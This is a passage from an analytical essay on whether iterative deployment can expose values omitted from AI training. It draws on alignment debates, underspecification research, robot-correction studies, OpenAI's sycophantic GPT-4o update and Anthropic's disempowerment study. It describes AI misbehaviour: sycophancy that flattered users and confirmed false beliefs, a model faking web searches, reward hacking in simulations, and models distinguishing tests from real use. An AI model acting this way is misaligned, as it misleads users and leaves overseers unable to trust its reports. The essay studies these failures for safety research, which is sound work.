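Developers could try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to take over and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this test relies on a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it becomes more capable, which nobody can fully test until the opportunity is real. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they couldn't reproduce, as with some space probes, but say those engineers had strong predictive theories that AI researchers lack.

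MIRI agrees that human values are too complex to specify exactly and that a superintelligence given only some of them might trample the others. But it thinks a more fundamental problem is that developers can't reliably instil any particular goal, even an incomplete one. On this view, developers would have only one try even if they left no values out.

The discussion under *a non review* contains two good replies. In one, a participant accepts that fatal mistakes differ from survivable ones, but points out that the two situations may still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The abstract distinction between Before and After does not show that a method that works in one is likely to fail in the other.

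An alignment researcher in the discussion disputes the idea of a single leap, arguing that developers will release a series of models with gradually increasing capability and responsibility. At each stage, they will use what they learned from earlier problems to deal with a slightly harder one. Bob would become a real mayor, then run a province, and only later a country. The researcher thinks it very unlikely that Bob would seem perfectly helpful in every job until the last, and expects failures of growing size along the way. If people ignored those failures, they would have had "many shots and missed them all". The incidents with OpenAI's long-running model fit this expectation, because they were visible and caused little damage.

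A critic answered that developers may learn from all those failures and improve their monitoring, but they won't find out whether it can stop a real takeover until an AI is able to attempt one, and they can't repeat that test.

These positions are more compatible than they sound, because having to succeed the first time at the last step doesn't rule out learning from the earlier ones. Whether the earlier steps reveal an omitted value depends mainly on whether any of them involved the missing concern. Lesser versions of Bob's job would probably test his honesty many times, but they might never test what he would do about a parliament if the country's first one met only after he took power.

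Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the expectation that developers must get alignment right the first time has been waning, partly because progress has been more incremental than some people feared. In the article, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment science team at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. This is good evidence about the models so far, but Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that all of those models belong to what they call "Before", the period when AI is not yet powerful enough to kill everyone.

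### How many attempts, and how much each one helps

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Steven Byrnes said he would have named irreversible catastrophe, not fast takeoff, as the real problem. Iteration will presumably find a solution eventually if one exists, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so within a given number of attempts. If capability rises extremely fast, developers get no attempts. A slower rise allows some, but there is still a deadline that developers can miss. The problem also changes somewhat between attempts as AI becomes more capable.

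Wentworth agreed with Byrnes. He said he had mentioned fast takeoff because people often cite it, but wanted to emphasise the many other ways iteration can fail.

Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth had set up a false choice between iteration working and iteration failing. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. Ngo proposed a spectrum of how well iteration works, with a threshold above which humanity survives. A technique that makes iteration work somewhat better could get humanity past that threshold, even if it would be useless against a much harder problem.

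Wentworth answered that companies already do this kind of iteration without help from alignment researchers. Customers see problems, engineers report bugs, and companies hire testers to find more. He thinks it would be a very odd coincidence if all this failed but a little extra research on RLHF succeeded. Ngo pointed out that Wentworth had also put the probability of iteration failing close to 1. Wentworth conceded the point and said he had been trying to give the argument with the fewest assumptions. He added that if he came to believe iteration could work, he would treat its usefulness as a matter of degree, but would still expect the remaining risk to come from problems it handles badly.

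Ngo also found it odd that Wentworth relied on a passage from Christiano, who considers the problem far less serious than Wentworth does. This is a reasonable objection to Wentworth's confidence, but Christiano's point about Bob could be right even if catastrophe is unlikely.

Suppose each release has the same chance, p, of leading the developer to find and correct a given omission, and the developer has N releases before the harm becomes irreversible. The chance of missing the omission every time is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 30 per cent, ten releases reduce that chance to about 3 per cent, but three releases leave it at 34 per cent. Byrnes's objection is about N, while Ngo's is about p, which a flawed technique can raise without bringing it to 100 per cent. In the fusion story, p is close to zero, so even a thousand successful tests would make almost no difference.

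The calculation unrealistically treats p as fixed. Apart from the changes Byrnes described, Wentworth's remark about companies gives a reason to expect p to fall. If developers tend to fix whatever customers notice, the omissions left after several releases will increasingly be ones customers don't notice. Complaints about a coding assistant could then become rare while the most serious omission remains.

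### A possibility without a known frequency

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* is a later reply to Wentworth by someone who also expects iteration to fail but doubts that anyone can be sure. It describes a human-level AI trained to be corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or shut it down. A very cautious team monitors the AI's reasoning and tries to improve the AI in small steps. The essay's guesses for the chance of disaster are 25 per cent from a jump in capability, 50 per cent from deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about what people are aiming for. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

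The essay presents these numbers as thinking out loud. They would be too pessimistic if a team careful enough to avoid one disaster were also more likely to avoid the others. Still, the highest number is for the danger most like an omitted value, which is training a system towards the wrong idea of what people want.

The discussion that follows is about whether good behaviour in tests can ever be enough. The essay's author compares the AI to an algebra student, who might cheat or learn a few tricks, but who can reasonably be said to know algebra after passing enough different tests. A critic replies that people who measure one thing to learn about another usually misunderstand how the two are related. The comparison is most convincing when the examiner knows what algebra includes, but a developer looking for an omitted value doesn't have a complete list of what to test.

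The argument from large shifts shows that a system could pass every test and satisfy its users while lacking a value that later turns out to be vital. But Wentworth chose his stories to show how iteration can fail, so we can't infer from them how often it does. Lawfare similarly considers Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis unproven. It says the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

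When harm is irreversible, even a low frequency can matter. Suppose future systems have a hundred omitted values, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden until it causes irreversible harm. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance instead, the chance of at least one falls to about 1 per cent. The argument is consistent with either figure, and with far more or far fewer omissions.

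## Whether small changes in conditions reveal what is missing

The number of omitted values that stay hidden depends partly on whether the omissions produce detectable signs under mild conditions. If they usually do, a developer who changes conditions gradually and watches closely should find most of them early. Otherwise, watching ordinary use more closely will not help.

### How two different systems can behave identically

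One coding assistant might choose the action that maximizes the proxy r̃, which counts time saved and users' ratings. Another might choose the action that maximizes r̃ + θf, where f measures the programmer's competence and θ is the weight on it.

Suppose the programmer wants to rename a variable in forty files. Nothing the assistant could do here would affect her competence, so θf adds the same amount to every score and the two assistants do the same thing. A developer could not tell the two assistants apart by reading such exchanges, however many there were.

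The assistants also agree when the proxy's favourite action, a, happens to be good for her competence too. They differ only if some other action, b, has an advantage in competence that outweighs its lower proxy score:

r̃(a) − r̃(b) < θ(f(b) − f(a)).

A beginner who asks for a whole function can create this kind of conflict, because hints would teach her more but take longer. Beginners are common, so this omission affects the assistant's everyday behaviour, although the developer may not recognise the effect without the second assistant for comparison. Other conflicts may never come up. The mayor of a town with no parliament, for example, never has to choose between his plans and a parliament's independence.

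A small change in conditions can greatly affect a particular value. Doubling the number of expert users might create no new cases where an AI's assistance conflicts with competence, while offering the same assistance to one class of beginners could create hundreds.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related problem. It calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave very differently under other conditions, and their test scores give no reason to prefer one over another.

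D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, a β of 0.5 with a D of 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 20. But in the standard model, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 53 per cent in the second. They show two forecasts that fit the early data identically but differ at the peak by orders of magnitude.

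More early case counts would hardly help, but a different kind of evidence would, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

The same problem appeared in larger models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made at the start of training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. In another test, two models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease gave equally reliable confidence estimates on images from the four types of camera used in training, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed on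 images from a fifth type.

These classifiers make predictions and do not pursue goals, so they are only an analogy for systems with omitted values. But they suggest a useful check, in which a developer trains several copies of a system and looks for new situations where the copies disagree. A disagreement would show that training had left something unspecified, even if nobody could yet say what it was.

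The check would fail if every copy had the same gap. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where good test performance conflicts with the behaviour people want. In those cases, identically trained models should share defects. An omitted value could cause either problem. If competence never affects the reward, some copies of the assistant might learn from human writing to protect it while others do not. If protecting competence takes time, training would tend to remove the concern from all of them.

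Recent work on language models gives some support to both possibilities. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that when models are trained with different seeds, their predictions become similar faster and more reliably for frequent words than for infrequent ones. Larger models also recovered more of this similarity late in training. This suggests that training produces more consistent results in common cases than in rare ones, though predicting a rare word is very different from handling a rare moral choice.

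*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a test closer to values. It compares models trained further on secure code with models trained further on insecure code, to see whether the insecure code makes their behaviour worse in general. Each model was trained with two seeds, and for three open models the result was statistically significant with only one seed. For one of these, Qwen3-30B-Base, the alignment score dropped by 0.34 with the first seed and 1.00 with the second. The evidence that the seeds differ is weaker for Llama-3.1-70B, which narrowly missed significance with the first seed.

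Agreement between a model's answers can also be misleading. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave language models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and collected ten answers to each. On one set of short problems, between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model, produced ten programs that all behaved the same way. The model had settled on one interpretation of each of these tasks, so its answers gave no sign that the description was incomplete. A developer who relied on disagreement to find gaps would have missed at least half of the incomplete tasks in this set, though an instruction missing from one request is not the same as a value missing from training.

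### Harm that grows and harm that jumps

Even when an omission affects behaviour, the early effect may be too small to serve as a warning. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. Five lowered the true reward, and in four of those the fall was sudden, as larger models switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the sudden falls occurred when they measured congestion by average speed instead of average journey time. A smaller model controlling a car on a slip road let it merge, which slightly slowed the motorway traffic. Larger models stopped the car before it could merge. The many cars already on the motorway kept up their speed, so the average speed rose, while the passengers in the stopped car remained on the slip road.

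An omission in Pan and colleagues' diabetes simulation had a more gradual effect. The reward reflected the patient's health risk but left out the cost of treatment. Larger models reduced the risk further by giving more insulin. Insulin was priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger model's treatment still cost more overall. Because there was no sudden change, someone checking the bills as the models grew could have seen the problem developing.

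Ignoring political cost in the epidemic simulation, by contrast, caused an abrupt fall. So an omission can cause either a gradual or an abrupt fall, probably depending on whether the system can change its behavior in small steps. An insulin dose can rise a unit at a time, but a model either finds the policy of early restrictions or does not. Two omissions in simulations cannot show which pattern is more common.

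Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward usually remained positively correlated even when pursuing the proxy did damage. A developer could therefore find that satisfied programmers tended to be competent, even while the assistant was making them less competent.

They then tried to detect bad behaviour without using the true reward, by comparing each model's actions with those of a smaller model that people had already judged acceptable. This approach is promising for omitted values because people can notice that the system has begun to act differently without having to name the missing value. In the epidemic simulation, the best of three detectors gave a bad model a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other two did so 60 and 45 per cent of the time. But the best detector in the epidemic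 simulation scored only 57 per cent on one of the traffic problems, and a developer facing an unknown omission wouldn't know which detector to trust. The bad behaviour also had to occur in the simulation before any of the detectors could detect it.

More recent evidence comes from real releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. For the kinds that varied most, the change between models was larger. This fits a pattern of mostly small changes with occasional jumps, though OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions between releases, which could explain some of the variation.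 The comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to count.

### What a million clean conversations establish

Suppose a developer checks n conversations and finds no failures. If each has the same chance p of containing one, and they are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains how to turn this into a limit on p. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which

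(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After a million conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about three in a million.

An upper bound of three failures per million conversations is a strong result for a product with a few thousand users, but a service that handles a billion conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 failures daily. The bound also does not mean that the next million conversations will contain at most three failures, a misreading that *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects. If the true rate were three in a million, the next million would contain more than three failures about 35 per cent of the time.

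The calculation also requires each conversation to be an independent trial with a constant chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Ten thousand conversations with programmers at one firm may provide much less evidence than ten thousand with unrelated people, because whatever protects one programmer from a failure probably protects the others.

The constant chance of failure is the main difficulty with a large shift. Suppose a proportion w of conversations takes place under unusual conditions. The overall failure rate is then

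p = (1 − w)p₁ + wp₂,

where p₁ is the rate under ordinary conditions and p₂ the rate under unusual ones. If w was zero during testing, the million conversations limit p₁ and leave p₂ completely open. It could be zero or it could be 100 per cent. Testing ten million more ordinary conversations would tighten the limit on p₁ without changing this at all.

A very small w is hardly better. If one conversation in ten million is unusual, a sample of a million has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If every unusual conversation leads to a failure and the world changes so that one in a hundred is unusual, the failure rate will rise from one in ten million to at least one in a hundred, although the system has stayed the same.

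Omitted values raise a further problem, because a conversation is called clean when somebody looked for a failure and didn't find one. If the developer checked only for bugs and rude replies, the million conversations give no upper bound on how often the assistant left a programmer less able to work alone, even under the conditions sampled.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Even when a sample contains no failures, a developer can learn more from it by measuring how close each conversation came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. If that probability is one in a thousand for a dangerous request, the model would probably refuse on a single try and look safe.

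They calculate this probability, p, for every query in a small sample and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relationship between a score and how rare it is:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the proportion of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the sample. The score that one query in n exceeds is about −(log n + b)/a. Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected top score by the same amount.

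Jones and colleagues mostly tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. A forecast that is too low can give a developer false confidence. The team's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores.

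They also tried it on behaviour more relevant to goals. With a model's help, they wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for an assistant, such as to help with sales or medicine. Under each set, they asked multiple-choice questions that included a bad answer, such as one that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. On questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.14, only a little better than the simpler method's 0.18.

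This is good evidence that a failure can show measurable signs before it happens. However, the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cases where the two distributions differ, and that people may use models in new ways as capabilities grow. They also had to choose a behaviour before they could calculate its probability, and nobody can choose one to test for a value they have not thought of.

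A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used 30 per cent of a set of harmful queries to reliably forecast the risk from the other 70 per cent. But the set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and was divided at random, so the two parts were probably very similar.

Forecasts do worse when the sample lacks a whole kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real messages marked as toxic. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that if a dangerous kind of message is too rare to appear in the sample, the forecast reflects only the common kinds.

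Schwarzer and Niekum also had language models guard a password while users tried to extract it. The strongest attacks made up 0.32 per cent of attempts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while the 891 attempts that simulated deployment usually contained at least one. When they sampled only the mildest family of attacks and forecast the results of the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. In this experiment, behaviour under mild conditions did not predict behaviour under harsher ones well.

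To solve this, they retrained the model until its behaviour on a small sample predicted its worst behaviour on a large one. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, even when the sample contained only mild attacks. But the training required existing examples of the harsher attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. This is the central difficulty with inferring an omitted value from ordinary use.

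### Simulated and staged shifts

If ordinary use does not create the relevant conditions, developers can try to create them deliberately. Williams and colleagues start with a less ambitious test of a new model in old conditions. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write one instead. Then they search the new replies for misbehaviour and use the results to predict how the model will behave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this method as an addition to targeted tests.

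The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84 per cent of cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 12 times and the prompts 7 times. Models were also much less likely to recognise the simulation as a test than they were traditional evaluations. A detector classified about 5 per cent of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but almost every conversation from traditional evaluations.

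The most encouraging result for omitted values is that a developer doesn't always have to name a fault in advance to catch it. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI had not been looking for this fault, but Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have caught it before release. However, this was a single, fairly common fault, and the dishonesty was visible in the conversation.

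The frequency estimates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator fault per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which they think engineers can reduce. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

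The predictions held up reasonably well under a moderate shift in what users ask. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a separate comparison, OpenAI found that 95 per cent of predictions from these public conversations were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate. So older conditions can be quite informative about newer ones for known faults in ordinary chat.

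Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal the dangers of a larger change, such as a model gaining a new ability to act, and that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million. Their simulations also cover only the next reply. Each reply from a coding assistant could look excellent even if a year of such replies left a programmer unable to work alone. OpenAI had already found with its long-running model that runs longer than those it tested could produce failures the tests missed.

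To study the programmer's competence, a developer would have to create the change in conditions itself. It could have a small firm use the assistant for all its code for a year, then take the assistant away for a week and compare the staff with those at a similar firm that had never used it. This could reveal the loss of competence while only one firm was affected. But the developer would think to run the trial for a year, or to take the assistant away at the end, only if it already suspected that competence was at risk.

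Trying many shifts at random would help only a little. If a developer lists 20 conditions, each either present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, and testing them all would still miss any condition not on the list. Someone also has to measure the right result. D'Amour and colleagues could discover the problem with the fifth camera because they knew that clinics use different cameras and had correct diagnoses to compare with the models' answers. In Wentworth's story of the fusion generator, nobody had thought of the right test.

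## Whether feedback points to the missing value

Even when conditions cause an omission to affect the system's behaviour, a developer learns of the effects only through feedback, which may not include them. If users like the effects, the feedback may also favour them, and training on it will make the problem worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, with responses geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

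OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with fresher data and changes to the model's use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

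Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

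The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly count OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update as a success. Real use revealed the problem in three days, after tests had missed it, and OpenAI removed the model after about five. It could do so before it fully understood the cause because it had an earlier version to return to. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. We don't know how much harm the model did in the meantime, but five days is long enough for someone to quit a job on bad advice.

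Critics can reply that the feedback signal helped cause the fault. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was not an independent check. A model trained to earn approval will probably pass a test of whether it earns approval, whether it has become more helpful or only more agreeable. This is close to Wentworth's worry that training on human judgements favours the faults people overlook.

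Both readings can be right because users give more than one kind of feedback. OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals its staff monitored in the days after launch, but doesn't say which feedback alerted them to the problem. A person might well give a flattering reply a thumbs-up, then complain about the flattery after a weekend of such replies. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits this explanation. It says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people tire of, but would help less when a programmer stays satisfied for years while her skills decline.

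The size of the change probably also helped users notice it, because they could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more agreeable every month for a year, users might never have seen a clear contrast to complain about. Releasing often and changing little each time, as Trager advises, limits the damage any one release can do, but it can also make a slow drift harder to notice.

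Training gave honesty the wrong weight but did not omit it, since the main reward signal and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, both still discouraged sycophancy. Honesty was missing only from the launch tests. The episode therefore shows how quickly a company can correct a fault that it already has a name for. It also exposed something closer to an omission. People had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work. The company recognised this partly because a much more obvious fault had drawn its attention to that use.

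### How users rate conversations that mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for less obvious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to cause one of these distortions.

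One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly lenient standard when there are only four levels.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they were right about elaborate plots against them. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs alone would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle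 had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

The researchers checked whether users objected by examining a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

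They then looked at conversations with signs of actual harm. Ratings were still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had made judgements or taken actions that went against their own values. Some users in the second group had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, then immediately regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The users with false beliefs mostly went on believing them. So ratings could reveal a harm if users recognised it, but could reward the behaviour that caused it if they didn't.

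Part of this difference comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified the harmful actions. They did so partly by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is likely to give a poor rating. The comparison also cannot show that misleading answers caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker ones. The people who choose to leave ratings may also be unrepresentative of users in general.

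Experiments can separate the effect of sycophancy from the traits of the people who seek it. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who studied real conflicts between people and found that talking to a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair the relationship. Ratings can also miss this kind of harm. The user may enjoy being told that he is right, and the friend he has quarrelled with, who bears some of the harm, cannot rate the conversation.

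Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to draw out disempowering answers, such as a direct verdict when a user asks the assistant to make a moral judgement for them. Claude produced 32 answers for each conversation. The researchers selected the answer that the preference model scored highest, first from a few of the 32 and then from progressively more, which increases the optimisation pressure. As the number of options grew, disempowering answers should have become more common if the preference model favoured them and rarer if it penalised them.

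Neither happened to any great extent. The preference model, which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was better than raw user ratings but still sometimes chose a disempowering answer over a better one. The test conversations were artificial, and the grader sometimes classified two answers differently for no apparent reason. Even so, the result suggests that a developer could train heavily on this signal without changing the problem much.

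The study is also good evidence for iterative deployment, because monitoring found a problem that the ratings would have hidden. But the researchers had to define disempowerment before they could count it. Their definition excludes the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The low rate for software development is therefore almost no evidence about whether programmers are losing their competence. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not have seen one person change slowly over a year.

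### Corrections that change the wrong weight

Even if users notice a loss and complain, the developer, or the algorithm that learns from the complaints, must still identify what the complaints are about. Robotics researchers have studied a version of this problem that is simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong.

In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a robot arm carries a cup near a person, who can push the arm to correct it. The robot chooses the path with the lowest cost, θ·Φ, where Φ lists the total of each feature along the path and θ holds the weights. After a push, the standard method updates the weights like this:

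θ_new = θ − α(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned),

where α sets how fast the robot learns. Say the robot's only feature is its height above the table. A woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her, and the push also happens to lower it by five centimetres. The difference in height is negative, so the update raises the cost of height. The robot then carries the cup lower but passes just as close to her as before.

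Being unsure of its weights would not help the robot, because no weight on height could represent the person's wish for more space. The flight-booking assistant had the same problem with Alice's carbon emissions.

More feedback can even worsen learning when a feature is missing. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) simulated 500 people teaching a robot arm. The simulated people differed in how much they cared about three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. Each gave one demonstration, then answered ten questions about which path they preferred. An existing algorithm, DemPref, learned well when given all three features. When it was given only two, its performance fell as it received more answers, because it treated each answer as information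 about those two.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose someone ranks paths by θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃, but the robot knows only f₁ and f₂. If f₃ tends to rise with f₁, so that f₃ is roughly cf₁, then the weights that best fit the person's answers are close to

(θ₁ + cθ₃)f₁ + θ₂f₂.

The weight on f₁ now also stands in for the missing value, f₃. More answers make the robot more certain of this weight without making it right. The robot can still perform well as long as f₃ rises with f₁, which makes the omission harder to find. It fails when a large shift breaks that connection. For example, a coding assistant might learn to write more comments because programmers who understand their code give better ratings. If it later writes so much code that nobody reads the comments, the extra weight on comments will no longer help programmers understand the code.

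Mehta and Losey's alternative needs no list of features, because it trains a neural network to predict reward directly from the state of the robot and its surroundings. It did better than DemPref when a feature was missing from DemPref's list, but worse when DemPref had all three. This is encouraging, but the algorithm could learn about the ball only because it observed the ball's position. A chat transcript doesn't contain what a programmer will be able to do next year, so even a flexible model given only transcripts couldn't learn that value. The simulated people were also far more consistent than real ones, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

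### Detecting that something is missing

A robot that lacks a feature may also dismiss good instructions as mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person giving a robot orders that are sometimes wrong. The robot uses past orders to estimate what she wants and may disobey if it expects another action to suit her better. A robot with the right features eventually did better than one that followed every order, but a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient one.

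Giving the robot extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still learned to do as well as possible in the end. Milli and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few, but designers can list only the features they think of.

They also found a way to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders while computing, for each order separately, which feature weights would best explain it. If the robot has the right features, it can nearly always find weights that make the order the best choice. If it often can't, some feature is probably missing, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

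OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-4o. Its testers felt that something was off, but this did not match anything the company measured, and OpenAI went with the measurements. Under the robot's rule, it would have sided with the testers. OpenAI has since moved closer to that rule by committing to block launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

Bobu and colleagues built a different check, based on effort. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot compares her actual push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

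β = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²),

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. A hard sideways push that barely lowers the arm gives a small β. The robot takes this as a sign that she was correcting something it doesn't know about, and hardly changes its weights.

In a trial, twelve people corrected either the height of a cup or its angle, and the robot knew about the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When it didn't know, the check brought its behaviour significantly closer to what people wanted. When it did know, the check made no significant difference. People also felt the robot learned fewer wrong lessons. But the check only stopped the robot from learning something false, without teaching it the feature people cared about.

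The approach may be harder to use with more capable models. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended it to full demonstrations, with promising results. But they warn that a robot with a richer set of possible goals can explain almost any single correction fairly well, and may then mistake a missing value for slight human error. They expect that exposing the gap would take a large amount of varied input, since each correction might fit some goal even if no single goal fits them all. Chatbot reward models can represent far more than a robot with three features can. They can probably fit most complaints, so developers may not see a poor fit that would alert them to a missing value.

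### Changing the scene instead of the robot

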